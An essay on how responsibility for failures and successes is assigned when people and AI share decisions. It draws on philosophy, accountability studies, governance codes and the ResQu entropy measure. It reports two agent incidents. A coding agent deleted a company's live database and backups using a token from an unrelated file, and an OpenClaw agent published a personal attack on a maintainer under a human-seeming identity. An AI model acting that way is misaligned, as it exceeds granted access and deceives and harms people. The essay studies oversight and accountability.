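# Assigning responsibility for failures and successes in decisions shared by people and AI

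## What responsibility means and why shared decisions obscure it

People in many kinds of work now make decisions with AI systems. A doctor compares her reading of a scan with a program's, or a bank clerk weighs a computed credit score. The person who used the system, the organisation that deployed it and the company that built it all contribute to the outcome, so it is often unclear who should answer for a bad result, and it can be just as unclear who earned the credit for a good one. Political scientists found a similar problem in large government departments decades ago, and since 2004 philosophers have debated whether machines that learn make it worse.

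Suppose a man comes to a hospital at night after a fall, and a technician scans his brain. The hospital's software, which flags scans that may show bleeding, does not flag this one. The radiologist, who has a long queue, looks through the images and signs a report that finds no bleeding. The man does have a small bleed, which grows by morning and leaves him with lasting brain damage. The radiologist, the hospital and the company that sold the software give different explanations, all of which can be true at once. The radiologist points to the software and to the pace of work that the hospital set. The hospital points to the radiologist, who signed the report, and to the company. The company replies that, in its instructions, it described the software as an aid and told physicians to read every scan.

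### What the word covers

Responsibility is hard to assign partly because the parties mean different things by "responsible". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the word's many meanings with a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer discusses in *Hart on Responsibility*, a collection edited by Pulman. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The courts then found him responsible.

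Role responsibility means the duties attached to a position before anything happens, like the captain's duty to his passengers. Hart used "role" broadly. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role responsibility. The radiologist has a duty to read scans carefully, the hospital to staff the department and choose its tools sensibly, and the company to test its product and describe its limits.

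Causal responsibility is the extent to which a party's own choices shaped the outcome. Hart used the term more widely, for storms as well as people, and in that sense the missing flag was also a cause of the man's injury. Causing harm does not by itself make anyone blameworthy. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a book chapter on AI and blame, illustrates the difference with a scientist who carries a glass tube of poison. If a fly in her eye makes her stumble and the tube breaks, she has caused her colleagues' deaths. If she drops it on purpose, she is also morally responsible, meaning that others have good reason to blame or punish her in particular. Whether the radiologist is morally responsible depends on facts missing from the story, such as whether a careful reader would have seen the bleed.

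In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a manager, a court or a professional tribunal. The actor must explain their conduct to the forum, which can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Consequences need not follow, but they must be possible, so a hospital that only publishes its error rates is not yet accountable to anyone. The radiologist may face several forums at once, each with its own standard. An organisation can set up such a procedure without first deciding who deserves moral blame. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* separates organised accountability from everyday praise and blame in this way, and argues that the organised kind has moral benefits that ordinary blame cannot provide.

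Liability is the legal obligation to pay for harm or to be punished for it. It can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Kiener (2024) points out in *AI and Responsibility* that under strict liability, even proof of due care makes no difference. So the company might owe the patient money without deserving any blame, while the radiologist might have to explain herself to a tribunal and owe nothing.

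### How responsibility gets lost

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson called one source of confusion "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Many people also contributed to the missed bleed. Engineers chose the scans used to train the software and decided how suspicious an image must look to be flagged, a committee bought the product, and a manager drew up the night rota.

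Bovens describes four ways a forum can respond. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, make the person at the top answer for everyone, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. He considers the last the fairest, and medical tribunals use it. It also requires the most evidence, whereas a court that treats the hospital as a single actor can avoid establishing who did what.

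Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that investigators can trace individual responsibility further than they usually try to. He starts from two ordinary conditions for holding a person responsible, which are that their act or omission was a cause of the outcome and that they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. In an organisation, this test invites the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". A radiologist, for example, could plausibly say that any colleague on the same shift would have signed the same report. Thompson answers that if the excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if, with no other sufficient cause present, the outcome would not have happened without it.

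Thompson also holds executives responsible for mistakes they did not specifically foresee, if they could have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were probable. By that standard, the hospital manager is not excused because nobody predicted this bleed, if it was predictable that tired people with a long queue would rely on the software. Thompson concedes that the harm from an oil spill or a banking crisis can exceed the total for which individuals could reasonably be blamed. To cover the remainder, he would appoint people in advance to monitor the organisation's structure and correct it, so that somebody is responsible for the next failure.

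In the problem of many hands, some people are responsible, but it is hard to identify them and work out each person's share. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, after a crew member left the doors open and nobody checked them. In a responsibility gap, by contrast, harm occurs and no one can fairly be held responsible for it.

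The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced that idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He assumes that people can be responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do, and the operator is responsible for the results as long as the machine behaves as described. Someone who lights a candle is therefore responsible if it burns down the house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Machines that learn upset this division because their behaviour changes after they leave the factory. In a neural network, the learned information is also stored in numerical weights that nobody can read directly. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th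 floor for half an hour. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this, so in his view it would be unjust to blame either.

The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. If the company fixes the weights before it sells the brain-scan software, the hospital can at least test the product on known scans, and Matthias accepts that test inputs reveal something about a trained network. He also considered having a human expert check each result and take responsibility for it. He rejected this remedy for one of his examples, a program that detects lung cancer, because its makers meant it for places that have no expert. The hospital in the invented case does have an expert, the radiologist, and on Matthias's reasoning she might seem to close the gap, provided that her check gave her real control over the result.

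The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that this proviso often fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, and the aircraft switched to a mode in which the computer no longer prevents a stall. A stall is the loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. A junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The design of the controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. At the most extreme angles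 the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so when a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators listed the sensors, the instrument feedback, the training and the crew's responses among the causes, while American headlines focused on the pilots. A typical report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the part. Elish attributes this in part to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failed handover is always treated as the pilot's failure. The instruction to "read every scan" protects the software company in a similar way, since it makes any missed bleed the physician's error.

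Elish argues that the pilots received a disproportionate share of the blame, but she does not clear them, and by her own account they had the time and knowledge to recover. She also does not think that every automated system produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in patients. The blame went to the manufacturer, partly because the public heard of the accidents only after months of inquiry. A few well-known disasters can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

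### Four gaps, and the people who deny them

Matthias was writing about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that gaps can also arise in other kinds of responsibility, and that trade secrets, outsourcing and organisational complexity can cause them even where no machine learning is involved. The right-hand column below applies their distinctions to the missed bleed.

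| Gap | What is missing | The missed bleed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Anyone who fairly deserves blame | The software fails on a rare kind of bleed that no one could have expected it to miss, and that a careful radiologist could also overlook |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | The radiologist cannot tell the family why the software raised no flag |
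| Public accountability | Public officials' ability to explain their actions to citizens | A state hospital cannot account for the software because the company keeps its workings secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | The engineers look only at average accuracy, and the managers assume that safety is the company's business |

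A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. An insurance payment, for example, would help the family without giving them an explanation. For this reason, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distrust purely legal and purely technical fixes. They favour designing the whole system of people and machines for meaningful human control, which requires that the system respond to relevant human reasons and that someone can answer for what it does.

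Other philosophers doubt that the culpability gap is real, or that it matters. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, observe that bridges sometimes collapse even though the builders took every reasonable precaution, and that society accepts that no one is to blame. Simpson and Müller would treat AI the same way, as long as its failures are as rare as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute, because engineers have settled what counts as reasonable precaution for bridges, but nobody has yet done so for AI. The reply seems right for a new kind of system, but it should weaken as standards for testing and use develop.

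Kiener finds too many responsible people instead of too few. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck. The parents are entitled to an answer from him, even if he can truthfully say only that he did his best and failed. Kiener concludes that a person must answer for a harm they caused if they had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. In an accident with a self-driving vehicle, that could include programmers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. But Kiener is talking about the duty to give an answer, while Matthias is talking about blame, so someone could accept everything Kiener says about the lorry driver and still hold that nobody is to blame for the missed bleed.

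Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, examined seven authors and found two starting points. Some think that facts about a person's control and knowledge settle whether that person is responsible. Others think that the practice of holding people responsible comes first and can adapt to new machines, and none of the authors who start there believes in a responsibility gap. Those who start from control disagree among themselves. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander who cannot control what an autonomous weapon does still controls the risk of using it, and one could argue the same of a hospital that buys software knowing that it misses some bleeds. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are welcome.

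We do not have to settle this dispute to analyze the missed bleed. In most versions of the case, someone could have acted differently, by testing the software on harder scans, allowing more time for each reading or looking again. There is a true responsibility gap only if everyone took reasonable care.

### When the decision goes well

Suppose instead that the software flags a faint bleed that the radiologist had missed. She looks again, the surgeons operate, and the man recovers. The same kinds of responsibility apply, since moral responsibility covers praise as well as blame. Bovens chose the neutral word "consequences" for his definition partly because forums also reward people. As many people contributed to this outcome as before. The radiologist made the final call, but she might not have made it without the engineers who built the software or the committee that bought it. Some philosophers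 use the term "achievement gap" for cases where a good result occurs and nobody has clearly earned the credit. A hospital that investigates only its failures will also not learn how often the radiologist and the software correct each other's mistakes.

### Five tests of a clear assignment

An assignment of responsibility that avoids these difficulties would have to pass five tests.

1. Someone makes it in advance. After the harm every party has a reason to point elsewhere, and a duty that nobody knew about cannot guide anyone's conduct.
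2. It names an identifiable person or organisation. "The team" or "the process" leaves the problem of many hands where it was.
3. It matches that party's control, including the time, information and authority to change the result. Otherwise it produces a moral crumple zone.
4. It covers good outcomes as well as bad ones.
5. Someone can enforce it. There must be a forum that can demand an explanation and attach consequences to the answer.

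A hospital can make the radiologist who signs a report responsible for it. The hospital adopts this rule before any scan arrives, the rule identifies one person, and a tribunal can enforce it. But the rule doesn't account for how much time she had or whether she could tell which bleeds the software tends to miss, and nobody invokes it when the patient goes home well.

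## Naming an owner and giving that person authority

The simplest way to assign responsibility is to name a single owner, as a hospital does when it makes the radiologist answer for every report she signs. BSI (2026), the British standards body, gives companies that adopt AI similar advice, holding that AI governance requires a clear owner. The reasoning dates back to at least 1979, when IBM taught its trainees that a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision, according to a manual that Burke (2026) quotes in *Agency and Accountability in the Age of Agentic AI*.

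A named owner decides whether to act on the system's output, can override it, and answers for the result. This arrangement fails when the organisation holds the owner responsible without giving them the power to decide or override.

Even an owner with full authority can use it too late. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how Jeremy Crane, the founder of the car rental platform PocketOS, gave a coding agent a routine task in April 2026. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing its own steps. This one was working in a staging environment, a copy of a service that programmers use for testing. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion destroyed the company's live database and its backups.

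Crane ran the company and had chosen the agent, so he was clearly its owner, but that did not help him on the day. An owner's authority over an agent has to take effect before the agent acts, through limits on what the agent can access and a list of actions that need approval.

Smith (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Who should own AI?*, which draws on a survey of 2,891 European leaders. Smith argues that good governance depends less on naming an owner than on building accountability into decision rights and managerial authority. The survey shows that organisations already spread accountability across levels and functions, but it cannot show whether those that do this well have fewer failures.

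### When the system decides and the worker explains

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who use AI systems in their jobs. Six worked in healthcare and five in finance. The other five, whom the study groups under management, ranged from a recruiting director to crew members whose shifts a scheduling system assigned. The workers demonstrated the systems during interviews of about 90 minutes at their workplaces. For each case, the researchers asked who made the decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences. They found that the AI systems played three roles.

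The clinicians described their software as an assistant that advises them but leaves the decision to them. "We make the final call," said a radiologist who uses a detection program. He wanted the program to warn him when it might perform badly at finding a bleed, for example because of the thickness or angle of the image slices, or because the scan did not resemble its training data.

When the system acts as an arbiter, it makes the decision and the worker explains it to someone else. Bank staff were in this position with software that approves or refuses loans. Customers asked them for reasons they did not have. One loan officer saw the system approve one of two friends in very similar situations and refuse the other. He could only say he was sorry. Two branch managers described bankruptcies caused by medical bills or natural disasters. They thought the software had misjudged these cases,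 but it gave them few ways to record the circumstances or correct the result.

When the system acts as a manager, its recommendation becomes the expected course of action. The recruiting director could reject the recommendation, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Nobody had to defend agreeing with it. Because overriding the system can leave workers feeling that they must justify their choice, a worker who is unsure will probably let the recommendation stand.

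Lee and colleagues use the term accountability-authority asymmetry for this mismatch, in which a worker must answer for an outcome that the AI system wholly or partly decided. They found it most clearly among the bank staff. A bank could reduce it by giving staff reasons they can pass on, including what the customer would need to change to get a loan, or by letting staff send a case back with new information. The second option does more, because explaining a wrong decision better doesn't correct it.

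The researchers acknowledge that the study has limits. Each role corresponds mainly to one sector, so the interviews cannot separate the effect of the arrangement from the effect of working in a bank or a hospital. The researchers did not interview the managers who chose the systems or the customers who received the decisions. The clinicians said they made the final decision, but the interviews did not measure how often they deferred to the software. Software described as an assistant could act almost as an arbiter on a busy night.

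Some support comes from other sectors. The blog SmarterArticles (2026) reports in *The Moral Crumple Zone* on a field study by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. They too found that employers expected workers to defend AI decisions they had not made. Workers who had no chance to go on learning from their clients tended to feel pushed into going along with the AI, because they had to justify its decisions.

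### One name or the whole system

Business advice on AI agents recommends both naming one responsible person and sharing responsibility, sometimes in the same article. In September 2026, Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe published an expert panel's views on whether governance that treats agents as "autonomous decision makers" will fail. MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group ran the panel. According to SmarterArticles, 72 per cent of the 29 experts who responded agreed or strongly agreed that it will fail, and 17 per cent disagreed or strongly disagreed.

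The vote is hard to interpret because "autonomous" has two meanings. Simon Chesterman, a panellist from the National University of Singapore, pointed out that an agent can be autonomous in the engineering sense without being morally or legally autonomous. Someone who accepts his distinction could vote either way, depending on which sense they have in mind. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would reject such treatment for high-stakes decisions but thought it might be fine for others.

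Based on these answers, the article recommends naming a human accountable for every decision, because courts, regulators and boards need someone to hold responsible. It also recommends governing "the system, not the agent", so that responsibility reaches the developers, the company that deploys the agent and the people who set its task. SmarterArticles objects that naming someone is much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility, so a company in a hurry will name someone and put off the rest. Another panellist, Amit Shah, had warned that calling an agent autonomous allows "blame laundering". SmarterArticles suggests that naming the nearest employee could also launder blame, by shifting it onto that person instead of the agent.

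The two recommendations are compatible if the named person is the first to answer but not the only one. In the missed-bleed case, the radiologist would explain what she saw and did, and the tribunal would then question the manager about the rota and the company about its tests. The recommendations conflict if the inquiry ends with her. The same problem can arise when the named person is senior. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* treats this as typical of the older approach, which assumes that investigators can trace a failure to one individual's choices. Muilenburg had far more authority than any radiologist, but dismissing him did not in itself establish which decisions about the aircraft had to change.

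### Responsibility divided by stage

Another option is to give each part of the work its own owner. Knowledge at Wharton's *Who's Accountable When AI Fails?* sorts the parties into four levels: the people who build and use a system, the organisations that supply guardrails and incentives, the national bodies that make and apply the law, and the international bodies that set common norms. Within the first two levels, a hospital and its supplier could divide responsibility by stage. The company would answer for testing the brain-scan software, the purchasing committee for choosing it, the manager for staffing the night shift, and the radiologist for reading the scan. Each could make and override decisions only within their own stage. This matches responsibility to control better than naming a single owner does, because the radiologist no longer answers for staffing.

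Problems can go unnoticed at the boundaries between stages. Suppose the company properly tested its software on thin-slice scans, and the hospital later switched to thicker slices to save time. The technicians used an approved setting, and the radiologist read the images she received. If the software now misses more bleeds, nobody has failed at their own stage, but noticing the problem wasn't anyone's duty. The hospital would have to make someone responsible for rechecking how the stages work together whenever one of them changes, and give that person the authority to suspend the software.

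### The four roles in Measure 8.1

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) instead divides responsibility by function. Companies that develop general-purpose AI models can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Measure 8.1 covers "systemic risks" from the most advanced models, which are large-scale dangers such as help with making biological weapons. It separates four responsibilities and describes who would normally hold them.

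| Responsibility | Task | Usual holder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Help the risk owners and check their work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
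| Assurance | Tell the board whether the measures are adequate | The head of internal audit or an equivalent, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The executives who own the risk make the decisions, the board can overrule them, and the other two roles give the board information that does not come from the owners. The head of research is therefore not the sole judge of whether research is safe. The next measure in the code deals with authority more directly by requiring the company's leadership to ensure that people with these responsibilities get the staff, money, information and computing power they need. But Measure 8.1 does not itself give the risk officer a veto. If the board is passive, a release can go ahead despite the risk officer's objection.

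The measure also applies only within the company, so it does not cover a hospital that uses the model, and a single missed bleed is not a systemic risk. A hospital could still copy the separation of roles. The head of radiology would own the risk from the scan software, a safety officer from outside the department would monitor it, a board committee would oversee both, and an auditor would check that the arrangement worked. A small clinic might not have enough suitable people for all four roles, and the code allows smaller companies a simpler version.

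### Chains of delegation

All of these structures assume that people know in advance who will do what. That is less likely to hold when an AI agent can hand parts of its task to other agents. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, propose rules for these chains of delegation in *Intelligent AI Delegation*.

Suppose a hospital administrator asks agent A to arrange follow-up appointments. A passes the scheduling to agent B, which has agent C send the messages. Under the proposal, A first breaks the task into pieces small enough that someone can verify each result. A then agrees a contract with B that sets B's role and limits, how often B reports and how much B may decide alone. B receives only the permissions its piece requires, perhaps to read certain patients' contact details but not to edit them. It can pass on to C only the part of those permissions that C needs. B checks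 C's work and sends A a signed report. If C sends the wrong messages, A holds B liable, and B seeks recourse from C.

In a long chain, nobody can expect the administrator to inspect the far end. Tomašev and colleagues therefore add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database. Under these rules, the PocketOS agent would have had permissions only for the staging environment and would have needed Crane's explicit confirmation before deleting anything irreversibly.

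The proposal is an untested design with at least two weak points. Software has no money, so an agent can "accept full liability" only if a company or an insurer backs it financially. The second weak point is that a person who receives too many requests for approval will start to approve them without checking. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger, and would let routine steps proceed without approval but require a justification or manual intervention when the system faces high uncertainty or an unexpected situation. They also warn against adding human experts to a chain merely to absorb liability, which would make those experts moral crumple zones.

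*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) argues that accountability after the fact fails structurally for agents, because they act at machine speed and a later investigation cannot undo what they did. It is right about prevention but overstates the case against accountability as a whole. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, list four remedies that an accountability process can produce: correcting the error, compensating the victim, punishing those responsible and preventing a recurrence. A late investigation may be unable to correct the error, but it can still deliver the other three.

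### Tracking and tracing

An organisation can follow all of these rules and still leave nobody in control. Meaningful human control, the standard that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour, is meant to identify such cases. Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven set out its two conditions, tracking and tracing, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

Tracking requires the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. One way to test for it is to change a fact and see whether the arrangement responds. Suppose the man who fell takes blood thinners, which make even a small bleed dangerous. The hospital now has a strong reason to examine his scan more closely. The arrangement does not track that reason if the software applies its usual threshold,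 the queue keeps its order, and the radiologist gets no extra time. It would track the reason if his medication moved the scan up the queue or triggered a second reading. Having a person at every step does not guarantee tracking and is not required for it, since software could make either change without human approval.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. In the hospital, the engineers may know which bleeds the software tends to miss but regard patient safety as the hospital's business, while the radiologist may know that she will be held responsible but not know about the misses. In that case, neither satisfies the condition. The warning that the radiologist in Lee and colleagues' study wanted would give the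 hospital's radiologist part of the knowledge she lacks. Alternatively, the head of radiology could study the test results and accept responsibility for using the software at night.

The conditions do not specify how much understanding is enough or whose reasons count when reasons conflict. A manager may want fewer false alarms because each one slows the queue, while a patient would accept many false alarms to avoid one missed bleed. The hospital has to choose between these preferences when it sets the threshold, and the person who makes that choice should answer for it.

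### When no one can be the owner

Some researchers doubt that better structures are enough. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that accountability is impossible in certain arrangements, regardless of effort. They call this constitutive AI unaccountability and compare being accountable to being a company director. Expertise alone doesn't make someone a director, because an institution's rules must create the position and give it to that person. Being accountable, in Bovens's sense, is a similar status, which institutions give to those they expect to be capable of it. If an arrangement includes no such candidate, nobody can be made accountable.

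The researchers drew their conditions from 15 published papers and from interviews with 27 AI professionals, originally conducted for a broader project on accountability. They identified 20 conditions in nine categories and turned each into a diagnostic question. Some questions concern organisations, such as whether a specific person is accountable for bad outcomes and whether that person has the authority to intervene. Others concern the technology, such as whether anyone can explain a particular output. Still others concern the AI system itself, such as whether it can learn from consequences.

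They then applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a well-known Python library. After Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. It used a human-seeming identity on several sites, and the person running it was not identified for over a week. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Hundreds of people had contributed to OpenClaw, its licence disclaimed liability, and it had no central off switch. The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions in this case.

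That number makes the result look more applicable to other systems than it is. At least two of the questions would probably get the same answer for any AI system in a hospital or bank: whether the system has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand or learn from consequences. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose an extreme case, the most autonomous agent system with public documentation, and that their findings may not apply to healthcare.

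Their argument is also milder than the phrase "regardless of effort" suggests, because they mean effort within the existing arrangement. They place the conditions on a continuum. At one end, an organisation can solve the problem with existing measures. For example, a company may be able to fix diffuse responsibility by allocating responsibility clearly and tracking what happens. Most conditions lie in the middle and require new rules or changes to liability or incentives, which the people who benefit from the present arrangement may resist. Accountability is impossible under any arrangement only at the far end, because an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse. Governance can then only move responsibility to people, for instance by making them liable regardless of fault, or restrict the system's use.

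So the objection still allows responsibility to be assigned clearly, but not to the machine. It also shows that in cases like OpenClaw, a rule naming an owner will fail until something else changes. The impossible end of the continuum also covers fewer cases than it seems to. Cranefield and Oren explore how software agents could take part in an accountability process. An agent could perhaps give a useful account of its actions even if a person has to bear the consequences. Waltermann, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, calls it a misconception that AI systems cannot be held legally responsible because they are not "real agents". If she is right, lawmakers can choose whether an AI system can be a party in court, although a judgment against it would still not make it feel remorse.

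The hospital does much better than OpenClaw on the same questions. It knows who used the software and who sold it, and it can name a person to answer for the result. It also controls the queue and whether anyone may suspend the software, which determine whether that person could have intervened. The harder questions concern the company. The radiologist cannot explain why the software raised no flag, and each update may make the hospital's own tests out of date. The purchasing committee can partly address this before signing a contract by refusing software if its maker will not disclose which bleeds the software tends to miss or give notice of changes.

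## Measuring how much the human contributed

A hospital that holds a radiologist responsible for every report can check how much she influences those reports by comparing them with the software's output. If she has followed the software on almost every scan for a year, she may be contributing little beyond her signature. Douer and Meyer (2018) turn this comparison into a number in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. The number measures causal responsibility, not blame.

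### The entropy measure

The measure uses entropy, which expresses how hard a result is to predict. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is always the same has an entropy of 0. A choice between two options that goes one way 80 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Entropy is the sum, over all possible results, of each result's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed.

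When a person makes the final choice after seeing a system's output, the formula is:

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the human's choice and Y is the system's output. H(X) is the entropy of the human's choices. H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who knows the system's output. The score is 0 if the output completely predicts the choice, and 1 if the output does not help predict the choice.

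Suppose the software flags 20 per cent of scans. Reader A reports bleeding on 90 per cent of the flagged scans and 2.5 per cent of the unflagged ones. For Reader B, the figures are 99 per cent and 0.25 per cent. Both readers sign every report and report bleeding on 20 per cent of scans overall, so H(X) is 0.72 bits for each.

Once we know whether the software flagged a scan, Reader A's choice still has 0.47 bits of entropy if it did and 0.17 bits if it did not. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.2 × 0.47 + 0.8 × 0.17, or about 0.23 bits. Dividing by 0.72 gives a score of about 0.32. The same steps for Reader B give only 0.036 bits and a score of about 0.05.

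| Per 1,000 scans | Reader A | Reader B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports bleeding on flagged scans (out of 200) | 180 | 198 |
| Reports bleeding on unflagged scans (out of 800) | 20 | 2 |
| Departs from the software | 40 | 4 |
| Score | 0.32 | 0.05 |

By this measure, Reader A contributes about six times as much as Reader B, although the hospital's rule makes them equally responsible.

H(X|Y) also equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two variables taken together. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, misprint this as H(X,Y) − H(X). The misprinted formula still gives the right scores for Readers A and B, because they report bleeding exactly as often as the software flags it, but it can give wrong scores for other readers.

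Douer and Meyer also predict the score before anyone uses a system. They assume a perfectly rational person who knows how accurate the system is and has some independent information. If the person and the system's designers agree on how bad each kind of error is, the score depends mainly on how well the person can tell the two kinds of case apart compared with the system. When the system is more than twice as good as the person on their scale, the person's predicted responsibility is below 20 per cent. When it is more than three times as good, the person's responsibility is close to zero. If the two are equally good, the person's share is about half, and it is higher if they are equally poor, because poor advice gives a rational person little reason to change their mind.

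As the hospital buys better software, the radiologist's predicted share shrinks, even if she works as hard as before and still signs every report. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies requiring a human "in the loop" can be misleading, since the human may make the final decision and still have little effect on the outcome.

### Two experiments with rectangles

People are not perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer compared the predictions with what students did. In the first experiment, 60 students played factory quality inspectors. They saw rectangles of varying height and had to reject the defective ones, which were taller on average. The overlap between the heights of good and defective items was large for half the students, which made the task hard, and small for the other half.

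A red or green square showed how the software had classified each item. Every student worked with two versions of the software, one that was right about 69 per cent of the time and one that was right about 87 per cent. They judged 100 items with each, the first 50 mainly for practice. They gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective item. The researchers calculated each student's measured responsibility from these choices. They also asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

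The second experiment gave 30 other students the hard task and two versions of the accurate software. One used the same threshold as before. The other was set so cautiously that it caught 99.6 per cent of defective items but also flagged 65 per cent of the good ones.

| Task and software | Predicted | Measured | Felt (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard task, less accurate software | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
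| Hard task, accurate software | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy task, less accurate software | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy task, accurate software | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: hard task, accurate software | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: hard task, over-cautious software | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the correlation was 0.98 between the predicted and measured averages and 0.94 between the measured and felt averages. However, each correlation uses only six pairs of averages, and a correlation can be high even when the predictions are far too low. In both experiments, students with the hard task and accurate software contributed over 30 percentage points more than the model predicted.

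Those students overestimated their own ability and overruled the software too often. They would have made better decisions by just following it. A hospital that set its radiologists a target for this score could therefore get worse reports, because the easiest way to raise the score is to disagree more.

The students' sense of responsibility tracked their measured contribution, but it depended more on how good they thought the software was. They learned after every item whether they had been right. A radiologist may not find out for months, if at all, so she has less chance to learn how much to rely on the software.

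### What the score leaves out

The formula uses only how often each combination of choice and output occurs, not whether the choices are correct. Someone who ignores the scans and tosses a coin scores 1, because the software's output does not help predict a coin toss. Someone who always writes the opposite of what the software indicates scores 0, because the output predicts their choice perfectly.

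The formula is also unfair to careful readers. Suppose Reader B studies every scan before she looks at the software's output, and often agrees with it because both are usually right. She scores 0.05, the same as a colleague who copies the software and changes a few answers at random. Douer and Meyer can reply that they measure the human's *unique* contribution, and that a reader who duplicates good software adds little to the result. Their measure helps a hospital decide whether it needs a second opinion on every scan, but it is a poor way to judge how carefully someone works. To tell careful readers from copyists, the hospital would have to record each reader's opinion before showing her the software's.

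*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes an alternative measure that counts only useful information. It treats the human's decisions as evidence and calculates how much better a decision-maker could do with those decisions and the AI's predictions than with the predictions alone. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would get no credit, but someone who reviewed each case carefully and always agreed with the AI would still get almost none.

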